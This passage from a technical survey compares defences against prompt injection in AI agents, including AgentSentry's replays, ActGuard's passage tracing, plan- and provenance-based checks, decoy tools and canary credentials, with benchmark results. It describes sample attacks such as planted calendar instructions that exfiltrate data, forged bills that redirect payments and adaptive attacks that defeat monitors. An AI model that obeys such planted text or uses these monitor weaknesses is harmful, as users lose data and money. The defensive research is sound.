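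He and colleagues then gave an automated attacker full knowledge of the defence and 200 tries at each of 61 cases. The attack success rate against MELON with Gemini rose from zero to 82%. Few real attackers can watch an agent's responses and try again 200 times, so 82% is close to a worst case. Still, MELON's near-zero scores depended heavily on testing it with attacks that weren't designed to defeat it.

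### Four replays

*AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) added the test needed for the bill, which checks whether the agent still makes the call when the text no longer contains instructions.

AgentSentry runs after a tool result enters the model's input and before the agent acts on it. It saves the conversation, the state of the running program and the exact text of the tool results. Each replay starts from this saved state and reads the stored results instead of calling the tools again, so a web page that changes between replays can't affect the comparison. The replays record proposed tool calls without executing them, so no email is sent during the test.

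The software also prepares a cleaned copy of everything that came from tools, searches and stored memory. It removes commands, claims of priority over other instructions, and directions about which tools to use. It keeps names, dates, amounts and other facts relevant to the user's task. For example, a calendar entry would keep its time and place but lose a line telling the assistant to forward the user's mail.

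The model then proposes its next step under four conditions, which pair either the user's real request or a neutral prompt with either the original text or the cleaned copy. The neutral prompt is an instruction to summarise the material and propose a tool call if the material suggests one.

Two agents are each about to send an email. The first agent's user asked for help scheduling a lunch, but an instruction planted in a calendar entry led the agent to prepare an email sending private data to a stranger. The second agent's user asked it to email a colleague the time of a meeting, and the calendar entry only supplied the time. The table shows what each agent would propose in one replay under each condition.

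| Replay | Email nobody requested | Email the user requested |
|---|---|---|
| User's request, original text | email | email |
| User's request, cleaned text | no email | email |
| Neutral prompt, original text | email | no email |
| Neutral prompt, cleaned text | no email | no email |

Two scores summarise the comparison. S^L is the effect of cleaning while the user's request is live, and S^M is the effect while the request is masked. If P is the share of replays that propose the email, then

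S^L = P(request, original) − P(request, cleaned)

S^M = P(neutral, original) − P(neutral, cleaned)

For the email nobody requested, S^L = 1 − 0 = 1 and S^M = 1 − 0 = 1. The email depends on the suspect text whether or not the request is present, so AgentSentry raises an alarm. For the requested email, S^L = 1 − 1 = 0. The email still appears after the cleaning, so AgentSentry raises no local alarm (one based on this step alone).

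The honest bill falls between these cases. Under the neutral prompt, the agent pays when given the original bill but not the cleaned one, so S^M = 1. With the user's request in place, the agent pays either way because the cleaned bill still lists the amount and the account, so S^L = 0. A rule based only on S^M would repeat MELON's false alarm; also checking S^L prevents it.

### The trend over three steps

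Planted text stays in the model's input and may take effect only several steps later, so AgentSentry also tracks how the scores change from step to step.

The details of the rule differ between versions of Zhang and colleagues' paper. The earlier version scores each proposed action by severity instead of checking whether one particular call appears. An action scores 2 if it would send data or change something, 1 if it only reads data or if the model's text drifts from the user's goal, and 0 otherwise. S^M is the average severity with the original text minus the average with the cleaned text, both under the neutral prompt. The user's influence, U, is the average severity with the user's request minus the average with the neutral prompt, both with the original text. When planted text has taken over the agent, the request makes no difference and U falls towards zero.

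The software fits a straight line to the recent values of each measure. With three steps, the slope is simply the third value minus the first, divided by two. Suppose S^M goes 0, 1, 2 while U goes 2, 1, 0. The slopes are +1 and −1, so the text is gaining influence as the user loses it. The two slopes combine into one risk score:

R = ½ × (fall in U per step / τ_U + rise in S^M per step / τ_M)

The constants τ_U and τ_M set the scale for each measure. A slope in the safe direction counts as zero. With both constants set to 1, R in this example is 1.

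When the software runs one replay per condition, as in the experiments, the earlier version raises an alarm if S^M is at least τ_M and either of these holds:

- R has reached a set threshold.
- The replay with the user's request and the original text proposes a tool call or drifts from the user's goal.

Since both routes need a high S^M, the trend can only add alarms at steps where the agent hasn't yet proposed anything suspicious. It serves as an early warning, but its effect on this benchmark was small. When Zhang and colleagues switched it off, attacks succeeded in six of 560 office tasks (1.07%), compared with none for the full system.

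This earlier rule doesn't use S^L, so we would expect it to flag the honest bill. The current version avoids this because S^L = 0 means no local alarm.

The earlier version also claims, incorrectly, that the user's causal influence, U, is the sum of a direct part, D, and the part that flows through the text, S^M. D is the difference the request makes when the text is clean. The paper's definitions instead give U = D + S^L − S^M. In its own calendar example, D + S^M is 2 at each of the first three steps, while U is 0. The alarm rule doesn't use the sum, so the error doesn't affect the experimental results. But the scores are best read as comparisons between replays, not as a measured division of responsibility between the user and the text.

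### Results on AgentDojo

Zhang and colleagues tested AgentSentry on 949 attacked cases from the enlarged AgentDojo, using three types of attack. One presents the planted instruction as an urgent or official requirement, another makes it look like documentation for the agent's tools, and the third puts short commands into data fields. They ran the tests on GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-turbo and Qwen3-Max, all much less capable than the leading models of late 2026.

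In the current version of the paper, no attack succeeded, utility under attack averaged 76.10%, and the false positive rate ranged from 2.06% to 5.15% (two to five of the 97 harmless tasks), depending on the model. The earlier version reported average utility under attack of 74.55% and a false positive rate of zero. The revised false positive rates are easier to believe because the earlier version also listed zero for MELON, which had stopped 9.28% of harmless tasks in its own paper.

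The earlier version's results for each model show what the two defences cost. The attack columns are averages over the three families.

| Model and defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Utility under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no defence | 78% | 50% | 26% |
| GPT-4o, MELON | 57% | 30% | 1% |
| GPT-4o, AgentSentry | 78% | 74% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, no defence | 72% | 40% | 39% |
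| GPT-3.5-turbo, MELON | 68% | 28% | 2% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, AgentSentry | 77% | 70% | 0% |
| Qwen3-Max, no defence | 86% | 58% | 33% |
| Qwen3-Max, MELON | 74% | 41% | 2% |
| Qwen3-Max, AgentSentry | 84% | 80% | 0% |

On every model, MELON stopped nearly all the attacks, but the agent finished fewer attacked tasks than it did with no defence. AgentSentry raised the share of attacked tasks that the agent finished by 22 to 30 percentage points.

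Results for the three attack families probably can't be compared, because each family seems to have been tested on a different set of tasks. The published percentages fit group sizes of 665, 140 and 144, which match the numbers of cases in the office and Slack settings combined, the travel setting and the banking setting, respectively. AgentSentry's utility was lowest against the attacks styled as documentation, at 64–66%, but that may only be because travel tasks are harder.

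Zero successes in 949 cases is strong evidence that the defense works against these particular attacks. The attacks' true success rate would very likely be below about 0.3% if the cases were independent, but they aren't, because they reuse a few templates. The figure also wouldn't carry over to an attacker who designs text to survive the cleaning.

If one task in a thousand were poisoned, only 2–5% of AgentSentry's alarms would be real, even if it caught every attack. This is tolerable because an AgentSentry alarm doesn't end the task.

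### Continuing from a cleaned state

After an alarm, AgentSentry replaces the original text in the agent's live input with the cleaned copy, and the model proposes its next step again. AgentSentry drops or replans high-impact calls that depended on the suspect text. If the model also proposes such a call with the cleaned text, AgentSentry keeps it but checks its arguments, requiring sensitive values to come from trusted context or structured data instead of free-form text. The agent then continues the user's task.

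In the current version's test of this design, a variant that only blocked suspicious actions had 55.36% utility under attack, compared with 92.32% for the full system. Blocking an action leaves the planted text in the input, where it can also divert the next step.

Rewriting text can lose a detail that a later call needs, and these losses add up over a long task. Cleaning only after an alarm limits them to tasks where something looked wrong. AttriGuard also replays each step with rewritten text, but uses that text only for the check. If a proposed call doesn't survive the replay, AttriGuard blocks it, returns an empty result with a warning, and lets the agent continue with the original text. With GPT-4.1-mini, utility under attack was 66.96% with this design and 54.35% when He and colleagues made the agent work from the rewritten text throughout. No attacks succeeded in either case.

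Letting the agent continue after the cleaning is risky in a way that the benchmark results don't capture. Suppose the forged bill contains both an altered account number and a line telling the assistant to forward some files. The forwarding call disappears in the replay, so AgentSentry flags the bill as hostile and removes the line. It keeps the account number, because that is a fact relevant to the user's task, and the agent then resumes and pays the attacker.

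An irreversible action that uses a value from the flagged document should wait until someone has confirmed the value in another source, even if the rest of the task goes ahead.

### Finding the right text to remove

The replays only show whether an action depends on the text that the cleaning removed. If the cleaning misses the planted instruction, the unwanted email appears in both replays, S^L is 0, and the email looks as if the user requested it.

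Two experiments indicate how much these defenses depend on this step. When Zhang and colleagues removed the cleaned copies from the comparison, the attack success rate on the 560 office tasks rose from zero to 22.50%. When He and colleagues weakened AttriGuard's rewriting so that it only turned structured data into plain sentences, the attack success rate rose from zero to 12.17%.

Cleaning too much causes false alarms. If cleaning removes the meeting time, the agent may look the time up again instead of sending the email, and a legitimate email will seem to depend on suspect text. Some kinds of work are more prone to this. *Agent-Sentry* (2026), a separate system with nearly the same name, completed 97.0–99.4% of harmless work in most settings but only 91.8–93.7% on GitHub and shopping tasks, where legitimate actions often take their values from bug reports and product listings.

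AgentSentry also treats the agent's own earlier output as trusted and leaves it unchanged in every replay. If the agent read a poisoned page three steps ago and wrote "next, email the report to the auditor" into its plan, that instruction stays in the plan however well the page is cleaned. The agent may then still try to send the email in the replay, even though the idea came only from the page. An alarm at the earlier step would prevent this, which is a good reason to test after every tool result instead of only before a risky call.

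AgentDojo rarely tests slow takeovers, in which the planted text affects the agent only after a delay. In most of the attacked runs, the text could affect the agent's next step. In a smaller group the effect came later, and AgentSentry usually raised the alarm within one or two further turns. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that current benchmarks contain few slow takeovers and recommend more replays per step where they are likely.

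### Deciding whether two actions are the same

Two replays rarely produce identical emails. If the software requires an exact match, it treats the original email as missing when only the subject line has been reworded, and S^L becomes 1 for an email the user wanted. If it compares only the type of action, it misses changes that matter. For example, if the user asks for an email to a colleague and the planted text redirects it to a stranger, both emails score 2 on the earlier version's severity scale, so with the user's request in place the cleaning appears to have no effect.

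AttriGuard accepts a call whose arguments match exactly and sends near matches to a second model, which judges whether the call still fits the user's task. When strict matching replaced the second model, task completion without an attack fell from 70.59% to 64.71%, and no attack succeeded with either method. MELON compares only recipients and amounts, which takes less computation and ignores harmless rewording but misses what an email discloses to a legitimate recipient.

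Random variation causes similar errors. Suppose a legitimate call appears in 95% of replays, whether or not the text is cleaned. With one replay per condition, the chance that it appears with the original text but not with the cleaned text is 0.95 × 0.05, or 4.75%. Over seven tool results, the chance of at least one false signal is about 29%. With five replays per condition and an alarm only when S^L is at least 0.5, the chance per step falls from 4.75% to roughly 0.1%. Setting the model's temperature to zero, which is meant to make it pick the most likely word every time, doesn't fully solve the problem. He and colleagues still saw results vary between runs. They think the main cause is that providers send identical requests to different hardware or versions of a model.

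AgentSentry needs four model calls after each tool result, in addition to the cleaning, so a seven-step task needs about 28 extra calls. Zhang and colleagues describe this as the same order of cost as an ordinary run, but it takes about five times as many calls. Five replays per condition would bring the number of extra calls to about 140. The replays can run at the same time, so the delay need not grow as fast as the number of calls. MELON roughly doubles the number of calls. In He and colleagues' timings with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the average task took 11.5 seconds without a defence, 16.6 with MELON and 32.4 with AttriGuard.

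### Claims that the cleaning leaves in place

AgentSentry's cleaning keeps factual statements because the agent needs them to do its work. A forged bill that contains no instruction, only the wrong account number, therefore passes through all four replays unchanged. The agent still chooses the payment after the cleaning, S^L is 0, and the money goes to the wrong account.

Changing what counts as controlling text would help only partly. In *Beyond Instruction Override*, Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026) propose treating any text as an attack if it tries to settle a question that its source has no authority to decide. A buyer's message that misstates the shop's refund policy would qualify, even though it contains no command. When the Amazon team tested a defence that finds and removes injected text, 2.4% of attacks on the agent's objective still succeeded, compared with 12.1% of attacks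 that made a false claim about the current state of affairs.

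## Tracing a tool call to the passage behind it

A replay can show that a payment depends on the retrieved text without showing which sentence is responsible. Investigators want to find that sentence, and identifying it also lets an agent that has to keep working discard one line instead of a whole document. ActGuard, by Wang and colleagues, starts from the call the agent is about to make and searches backwards for the passage that led to it.

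### How ActGuard checks a call

1. Prediction. Each time the agent writes a tool call, it also names one to three tools it may need next. It predicts only the names, since the arguments depend on results it hasn't seen.
2. Comparison. At the next step, the software checks whether the proposed tool is among those names.
3. Search. The software cuts all earlier tool results into passages of 80 to 180 characters and merges near-copies. If the tool is unexpected, it fetches the five passages closest in meaning to the call and scores how far each one favoured that tool. If the tool is expected, it fetches the five passages that best match the arguments, such as an account number or a web address, and skips the scoring.
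4. Judgement. A second model, the verifier, reads the selected passages and their neighbours alongside the user's request, the proposed call and the earlier tool results. It marks any passage that contains a planted instruction.
5. Repair. The software masks the marked passages with a placeholder, and the agent proposes its action again. The new action goes through the same check, with at most two repairs per action.

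Whether a tool was expected isn't enough to decide whether to block or allow the call. The payment tool, for example, is expected after an agent reads a bill. The agent will call it whether or not a planted line has redirected the money, so the attack shows only in the call's arguments.

Merging near-copies stops duplicates from hiding one another's influence, as they do in leave-one-out scoring.

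### Scoring a passage

Call the proposed tool f and the likeliest of the predicted tools g. The score for a passage s measures how much f's advantage over g shrinks when the software masks s. For tool names one token long, it is

Δ(s) = ln[P(f | q, H) / P(f | q, H without s)] − ln[P(g | q, H) / P(g | q, H without s)]

where q is the user's request and H the history. For longer names, the software divides each logarithm by the number of tokens in that tool's name, so that length alone doesn't affect the comparison.

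Suppose a user has asked for a summary of the inbox. The agent was expected to read another email but proposes a bank transfer.

| Text in the history | P(transfer) | P(read email) | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.60 | 0.20 | – |
| Without passage A | 0.05 | 0.70 | 3.74 |
| Without passage B | 0.58 | 0.21 | 0.08 |

For passage A, Δ = ln(0.60/0.05) − ln(0.20/0.70) = 2.485 + 1.253, or about 3.74. The transfer is three times as likely as reading an email with the passage in place, but only one-fourteenth as likely without it. Passage B has little effect, with a score of 0.034 + 0.049, or about 0.08.

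ActGuard sends the verifier any passage that scores above zero, so it sends both. A passage unrelated to the tool call often scores slightly above zero by chance. Wang and colleagues tried higher thresholds, which reduced verifier calls and false alarms but let more attacks through.

The probabilities come from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model that runs locally, not the agent's own model. The score therefore shows which passage would have influenced Llama. Llama is a reasonable substitute for the agent's model when the injection is crude and works on most models, and the scoring also worked with the four other models that Wang and colleagues tried. It would be less reliable for text written to influence one particular agent.

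Splitting the text into passages can also cause misses, because a planted instruction can straddle a boundary so that neither half has much effect alone. ActGuard therefore sends the neighbouring passages to the verifier. *What Guides the Agent?* (2026) makes a similar objection to methods that score whole passages or documents, and instead uses the model's attention to find the exact words that determined the tool call. This requires access to the model's internals, which customers of a commercial model usually don't have.

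### How much depends on the verifier

With such a low threshold, the scores mostly narrow the search, and the verifier's output determines what the agent can still read. Wang and colleagues varied the verifier on AgentDyn but kept GPT-4o-mini as the agent. Attacks succeeded about 2% of the time with either GPT-5-mini or GPT-4o-mini as verifier. But the agent finished 47.5% of attacked tasks with GPT-5-mini as verifier and only 24.0% with GPT-4o-mini, because 31% of the passages GPT-4o-mini marked were harmless, compared with 12.5% for GPT-5-mini.

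Planted text is rare in ordinary work, so most of what the verifier marks would be harmless. When it marks harmless text by mistake, the agent loses a few lines rather than the whole task, though those lines may include the invoice total.

The verifier also explains what ActGuard does with the bill whose account number an attacker has changed. The argument search would lead straight to the line with the false account. The verifier's instructions, however, class a bill's payment details as ordinary task information, so it would let the line through. ActGuard would have found the right passage and had no reason to object to it. (A record of that match would still help someone investigating the payment later.)

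Wang and colleagues tested two attacks on ActGuard itself. One repeated the planted instruction many times to crowd the search results, and the other added a sentence telling the verifier to pass the text. Neither raised the attack success rate, although heavy repetition used up the agent's attempts and left some tasks unfinished. ActGuard's robustness is still uncertain because the attack text was fixed in advance in both tests. MELON also looked nearly perfect until an attacker could revise the text after each failure.

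### Results on the two benchmarks

The table gives AgentDyn results for an older model and one from 2026. DRIFT, the strongest competitor, plans the sequence of tools in advance and has a model judge any departure from that plan.

| Model and defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, no defence | 46.7% | 35.4% | 51.1% |
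| GPT-4o-mini, DRIFT | 18.3% | 19.1% | 3.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini, ActGuard | 48.3% | 47.5% | 2.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, no defence | 70.0% | 67.7% | 5.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, DRIFT | 33.9% | 35.5% | 0.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, ActGuard | 60.0% | 57.5% | 0.0% |

ActGuard improves GPT-4o-mini with almost no drawback. The case is weaker for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which resisted about 95% of the attacks without it. ActGuard stopped the remaining 30 of 560, but the agent completed ten percentage points fewer tasks, whether or not it was under attack. That loss is worth accepting for an agent that moves money, but probably not for one that drafts replies.

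A third set of results, for Gemini 2.5 Flash, seems to overstate the benefit of the defence. Wang and colleagues report that the model completed 5.0% of harmless tasks undefended and 26.7% with ActGuard. It isn't obvious how a defence could make an agent complete five times as many harmless tasks, and Li and colleagues measured 30% for the same undefended model, so the low baseline is more likely due to a problem with the set-up.

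On AgentDojo, with GPT-4o-mini, ActGuard cut the attack success rate from 33.9% to 0.4%, and the agent completed 59.9% of attacked tasks. DRIFT did nearly as well, with an attack success rate of 1.9% and 57.9% of attacked tasks completed, because few AgentDojo tasks require a change of plan.

The argument search contributes most of the security. When Wang and colleagues removed it, the attack success rate on AgentDyn's daily-life tasks rose from 3.0% to 24.5%. When they instead removed the scoring of unexpected tools, the rate rose to 8.5%. ActGuard roughly doubled the time per task with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, from 54 to 106 seconds, while DRIFT took 237 seconds.

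### Predicting one step or the whole task

Wang and colleagues also compared next-step predictions with a plan made once at the start. With GPT-4o-mini, the next-step predictions matched the agent's actual run 65.9% of the time without an attack and 61.1% with one. The fixed plan matched 10.2% of the time without an attack and never with one. These figures measure prediction accuracy, not task completion.

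Much of the gap may come from compounding errors. If each prediction is right 66% of the time and the errors are independent, seven in a row will all be right only about 5% of the time. Even the next-step prediction is wrong a third of the time, so ActGuard treats a wrong prediction as a reason to inspect the text, not to block the call.

Defences that do enforce an early plan greatly reduce the number of legitimate tasks an agent completes. CaMeL turns the user's request into a program before the agent reads anything, then runs that program under strict rules about where data may go. No attack succeeded against it on AgentDyn, but Li and colleagues found that it completed none of the tasks with any model. DRIFT, which allows some departures from the plan, reduced the share of harmless tasks that GPT-4o completed from 53.3% to 30.0%.

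*PlanGuard* (Gong and Deng, 2026) makes an early plan, separately from the agent, and checks the agent's tool calls against it. A planner receives the user's request and the tool descriptions, but no retrieved text, and lists the calls the task should need. The software allows any call that matches the list exactly and blocks any call to a tool that isn't on it. If the tool is listed but the arguments differ, a second model decides whether the difference is harmless, such as "last_week" written as "lastweek".

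Gong and Deng tested this with DeepSeek-V3.2 on InjecAgent, a benchmark of 1,054 attacks, after telling the agent to obey any command in a tool result. The attack success rate fell from 72.8% to zero, with a false positive rate of 1.49%. The exact-match rule alone also stopped every attack, but it blocked 27–38% of harmless actions, so the second model helped by letting such actions through.

InjecAgent suits this design unusually well because its user tasks take a single step, which a planner can foresee, and its attacks typically call for a tool that the user's task doesn't need. Gong and Deng claim that an agent behind PlanGuard "cannot deviate from the user's intent", but they concede that when a user asks the agent to pay the bill in an email, the planner can confirm the payment but has nothing to check the account against. The second model is also less isolated than the planner, because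 it reads the agent's stated reasoning, which poisoned text may have shaped.

Planted text can corrupt an agent's answer even when the plan is correct and every tool call is the one the user wanted. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) gives the example of an agent that summarises an invoice, obeys planted text, and reports a total of $50 instead of $500.

### When the plan should change

AgentDyn's tasks include many third-party instructions that an agent should follow. For example, a bank requires a one-time code for a transfer above $500, a shop emails an invoice instead of displaying it, and a code repository rejects an upload until the agent has downloaded the latest version.

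Suppose an agent plans to pay a bill by reading the file and making the transfer, but the bank then asks for a code it has sent to the user's inbox. Opening the inbox departs from the plan, but it is the right thing to do because the payment the user requested can't go through without the code, and the code goes only to the bank. If a line in the bill had instead asked for the code to be emailed to a "payment processor", the agent would open the same message with the same tool, then send the code to a stranger. Comparing tool names would not distinguish the two cases until the agent sent the email, and might not distinguish them at all if the task already involved sending email.

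An instruction can also serve the user's task but exceed what the user authorised. AgentDyn's repository says a conflict can be resolved by either downloading the latest version first or forcing an overwrite. Both let the upload finish, but forcing an overwrite may destroy a colleague's work, which a request to upload a file doesn't obviously permit.

How much the plan may change depends on how much of it the user left open. *Trident* (2026) distinguishes three degrees. A request to tell Jane that the user will be 15 minutes late leaves nothing open. A request to finish the catering tasks in Jane's email specifies the sender and the topic but leaves the actions to the email, so the plan may change to include ordering food but not changing a password. The paper argues that no policy can always distinguish the user's intent from an attacker's when the request is "Do what Jane's email says",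 because the user has let the email's text determine the whole task.

*ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of this last kind of request. A user asks the agent to follow the instructions John has emailed about a code repository. DRIFT refuses the first step in John's email because it isn't in the plan, which was drawn up before the agent opened the email. A defence could instead ask a model whether the new step looks reasonable, but that model would have to read text the attacker may have written. *APEX* (2026) describes this as a dilemma for every fixed plan, and says that methods that track the origin of each value offer a way around it.

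### Recording where each argument came from

*Agent-Sentry* applies this idea by having the agent's model label every argument as it writes the call. The label names the source, either the user's request or an earlier tool result, and says whether the model copied the value, derived it or made it up. Three checks follow:

1. A classifier trained on recorded runs looks at the order of the calls and the sources of their arguments, without reading the retrieved text, and allows the call, blocks it or passes it on.
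2. A list of recipients, accounts and similar values from earlier harmless runs clears familiar values that come from trusted sources.
3. A language model reads the user's request and a short excerpt of the source, and judges whether the value came from ordinary content or from a passage giving orders. About 3% of decisions get this far.

The source of a value matters because the same value can be right in one task and wrong in another. In some tasks built on AgentDojo's office workspace, the user asks the agent to email a colleague named Lily, while in others a planted instruction does. A list of permitted recipients either allows both emails or blocks both. When the instruction is planted, Agent-Sentry records that her address came from a tool result, and its third check finds that the user never asked for an email.

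The system blocked 96.8% of the successful attacks in its own collection of 5,380 recorded runs and allowed 96.4% of the harmless runs. Its headline result for AgentDojo and AgentDyn is 94.3% of attacks blocked and 95.1% of harmless runs allowed. That result is less informative because it comes from a version with hand-written rules that the researchers fitted to the same runs they tested it on. On runs held back from the fitting, that version blocked 93.2% of attacks and allowed 87.1% of harmless runs. The trained classifier, fitted only to the system's own collection, allowed 64.4% of the harmless runs from the two benchmarks.

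Much of that drop comes from how users phrase their requests. The benchmark tasks amount to "read this file and pay the bill", so legitimate and planted account numbers both come from the file. Requests in Agent-Sentry's own collection usually include at least one sensitive value, such as the account number, and only the amount has to come from the file. The software can then compare the payment with an account number it can trust because the user typed it.

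The labels are a weak point because the attacker is trying to mislead the same model that writes them. Agent-Sentry checks whether a value appears in its claimed source and also searches untrusted text for it. According to the paper, this reduces the problem but does not eliminate it.

In ROPE, by Ma and colleagues, software rather than the model labels each text's origin, using evidence the platform already holds, such as the authenticated sender of an email or the bank's log of the user's own payments. Before the agent reads anything, a model that sees only trusted input, including the user's request, decides which origins are acceptable for each sensitive argument. Ordinary code then checks that the whole proposed value appears in text from one of those origins. The agent can still change its plan, and rewording the planted text can't change whether a given value passes the check.

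Setting the rule for each task makes a large difference. With GPT-4o-mini on AgentDyn, the agent completed 18.3% of harmless tasks when every value had to come from the user's request. Accepting any value found in the environment raised that to 35.0%, but 30.6% of attacks succeeded. ROPE, which sets the rule for each task, completed 36.7% of harmless tasks, and 0.3% of attacks succeeded.

The guarantee holds only if the platform's records are accurate and the named sender wrote the text. Forwarded mail doesn't meet the second condition. In Trident's main example, Jane forwards a caterer's invoice, so the message has her authenticated address but a stranger's bank details.

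### A payee that appears only in the bill

ROPE blocks payment of both the unaltered bill and the forged one. In one harmless AgentDyn task, the user asks the agent to download an electricity bill and pay it according to the instructions inside. The payee's account appears only in the bill, so ROPE blocks the payment and the task fails. Of the 96 failed harmless runs in which ROPE had refused a call, 83 failed for this reason. ActGuard and Agent-Sentry's third check would probably let both payments through, because neither bill contains an order to the agent that looks out of place. Agent-Sentry's paper says that a realistic fake invoice can pass.

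*Trident* gets further by using a record the attacker can't write to. For the caterer's invoice, an administrator has approved a rule that permits one payment of up to $5,000 to an account in the company's vendor records. The email can influence which vendor the agent looks up, but the account number comes from the record. The amount still comes from the email because no trusted record contains it. An attacker could therefore inflate the bill to $5,000, but the money would go to a genuine vendor.

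If a supplier really has moved banks, the new account isn't in the records yet, so the rule also blocks payments to it, however many emails arrive about the change. Someone has to confirm the new details and update the record before the agent can pay.

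## Decoy tools and planted credentials as alarms

A tripwire is a condition, fixed in advance, that stops the agent or raises an alarm when it is met. A defender can choose a condition that harmless work should never meet, such as the agent calling a tool that no task needs, sending out a password that opens nothing, or proposing a tool call after reading a document when it has no task. Software can detect all of these events without interpreting any text. A tripwire can work without the trusted record that someone has to maintain for the vendor rule, and without the model that most of the other checks need to judge whether a passage or an argument belongs in the task.

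### Decoy tools in prompt-shield

Security teams have long set up honeypots, fake servers or files that nobody has a legitimate reason to touch, so any contact suggests an intruder. InfoQ (2026) reports that the security company CyberArk uses "honeypot actions" as one layer of its defences for agents. Munirathinam (2026), in *Beyond Pattern Matching*, describes a version for prompt-shield, an open-source library of injection detectors.

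The developer adds fake tools, which do nothing when called, to the list that the agent sees. The library supplies five default names for them, including "admin_shell" and "system_key_dump". Whenever the agent calls a tool, the software checks the tool's name against the list of decoys and raises an alarm if it matches.

Munirathinam claims "one hundred percent precision" for this alarm, meaning that every alarm is real, because no harmless request leads to a decoy. That figure follows from the definition of a decoy, and nobody has measured it. The detector's 20 unit tests check, for example, whether it recognises a decoy's name in different agent frameworks' formats. The paper's benchmarks omit the detector, so its recall and false positive rate are also unmeasured.

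The claim fails if an agent could call the decoy for a harmless reason. An agent whose ordinary tools keep returning errors might try "internal_debug_console", another of the default names, to diagnose the problem, as an engineer would. A more sinister name would reduce these false alarms, but a hijacked agent would also be less likely to call the tool.

The detector's second mode raises an alarm when the input merely mentions a decoy's name. The definition of a decoy doesn't guarantee that such a mention is malicious, and a bug report or a copy of prompt-shield's own documentation could set off the alarm. Nakibly and Babo's keyword search on GitHub had the same problem. The default names are public, so operators should replace them with their own.

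### Perfect precision, low recall

A decoy tool can have perfect precision as an alarm and still miss almost every attack. An attacker who wants money needs the agent to use the real payment tool, because a decoy can't move any. For example, a bill with an altered account number would never lead an agent to a decoy.

Rassul and Rashid (2026), in *AgentShield*, measured how often decoys detect attacks. They gave agents three decoy tools, five fake credentials and a list of approved values, such as known account numbers, and ran 512 attacked AgentDojo cases on each model. The success rates in the table come from runs without a defence.

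| Model | Attack success rate | Decoy tool alarms | Approved-list alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.0% | 15 | 120 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.0% | 59 | 127 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.8% | 0 | 105 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7.2% | 8 | 106 |

About 51 of the 512 attacks succeeded against GPT-4o-mini, so the 15 decoy alarms could have caught at most 29% of the successful attacks. With GPT-5-mini, the decoys triggered 59 alarms, although no attack reached its goal. Those alarms are still useful because the defender can learn from them that a document is poisoned before someone tries a more effective version of the attack.

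The paper's main result is that the three layers together caught 90.7% of successful attacks on GPT-4o-mini and all of those on GPT-5-mini. These percentages are based on 129 and 125 successful attacks, but those counts are hard to reconcile with success rates of 10% and zero, so the result is weak evidence of recall.

Rassul and Rashid also conclude that warning an agent about a decoy doesn't reliably stop the agent from calling it, since agents called decoys 87 times despite such warnings. But that total covers all the attacks the researchers designed to evade the defence, and one of their published examples contains an order to run a decoy.

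There were no false alarms in 485 harmless runs with GPT-4o-mini, which gives an upper limit of 0.79% on the false positive rate. But these runs were 97 tasks repeated five times each. If the repeats add little new information, the upper limit is closer to 3.8%, which is what the same calculation gives for 97 runs.

Even with a much smaller error rate, precision would fall far below the claimed 100%. In the earlier example, 100 of 100,000 tasks are poisoned. If the decoy catches 3% of the attacks, it raises three real alarms and misses 97 poisoned tasks. If one harmless task in 10,000 also touches the decoy, there are about ten false alarms, and only 23% of alarms are real. A test of 485 runs would probably not reveal an error that rare.

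Reviewing thirteen alarms is still very little work, and Rassul and Rashid's three layers together add less than 50 milliseconds to a tool call. The checks also work the same way for planted text in any language, whereas ProtectAI's classifier, in the same study, wrongly flagged 97.5% of harmless Kurdish texts and 75.0% of harmless Arabic ones. Decoys add little work or delay to a defence that catches most attacks by other means, but they are a poor substitute for such a defence.

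### Planted credentials

A planted credential, or canary, is a fake password or access key left where a thief might find it. It can trigger an alarm when it appears in something the agent is about to send, or when someone tries to log in with it. A login attempt reveals the theft even if nobody noticed it at the time.

The five fake credentials in AgentShield raised no alarms in the standard tests, because AgentDojo's agents never opened the files that held them. They did raise alarms during attacks aimed at stealing credentials.

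Chauhan and Revankar (2026), in *Caught in the Act(ivation)*, put fake credentials directly into the model's input and scanned its replies for them. To make the fakes realistic, they counted how often characters follow one another in each type of credential and generated new strings from those patterns. They added random noise to the counts to limit how much any single real credential could influence the fakes. They tested separately whether the fakes were convincing, because the noise only protects the real credentials.

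A search for an exact string needs no threshold, but a detector that scores its matches does. Chauhan and Revankar set theirs by split conformal calibration, which in its standard form works like this:

1. Run the detector on n harmless replies that played no part in building it, and record their scores.
2. Choose the false positive rate to tolerate, α.
3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest, and take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold.
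4. Raise an alarm when a new reply scores above the threshold.

With 999 replies and α = 1%, the threshold is the 990th-lowest score. If the next harmless reply comes from the same kind of work, its score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so it has at most a 1% chance of exceeding the threshold.

The study's target was 99% coverage, presumably meaning the share of harmless replies that stay below the threshold. Measured coverage was 98.4% without calibration and 99.8% with it. Precision and recall were 100% in both cases on a small set of scenarios, so the main demonstrated benefit of calibration is that nobody had to tune the threshold by hand. A 1% false positive rate would still produce about 1,000 false alarms in 100,000 tasks. Guaranteeing a rate of 0.01% would require calibrating on at least 9,999 harmless replies, and the guarantee would no longer hold if the agent's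 ordinary work changed.

The number of fakes matters too. If the model's input contains m real credentials and k fakes, and an attacker takes one at random, the chance of detection is

k/(m + k) × (1 − β)

where β is the chance that the detector misses a leaked fake. With one real credential, four fakes and β = 1%, the result is 79%. Reaching 95% would take 24 fakes. If the surrounding text reveals which credential works, an attacker can ignore the fakes and the chance falls to zero. A safer arrangement is to pass real credentials directly to the tools and keep them out of the model's input. Then m is zero, and any credential the model can leak is a fake.

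Scanning replies for planted credentials caught 30% of a mixed set of attacks with no false alarms, but only 6% of 50 synthetic conversations in which the secret leaked gradually. Another limitation is that Chauhan and Revankar's prototype, unlike AgentShield, doesn't scan tool-call arguments. They call this a severe blind spot because agents use credentials mainly in those arguments.

### Traps for attacking agents

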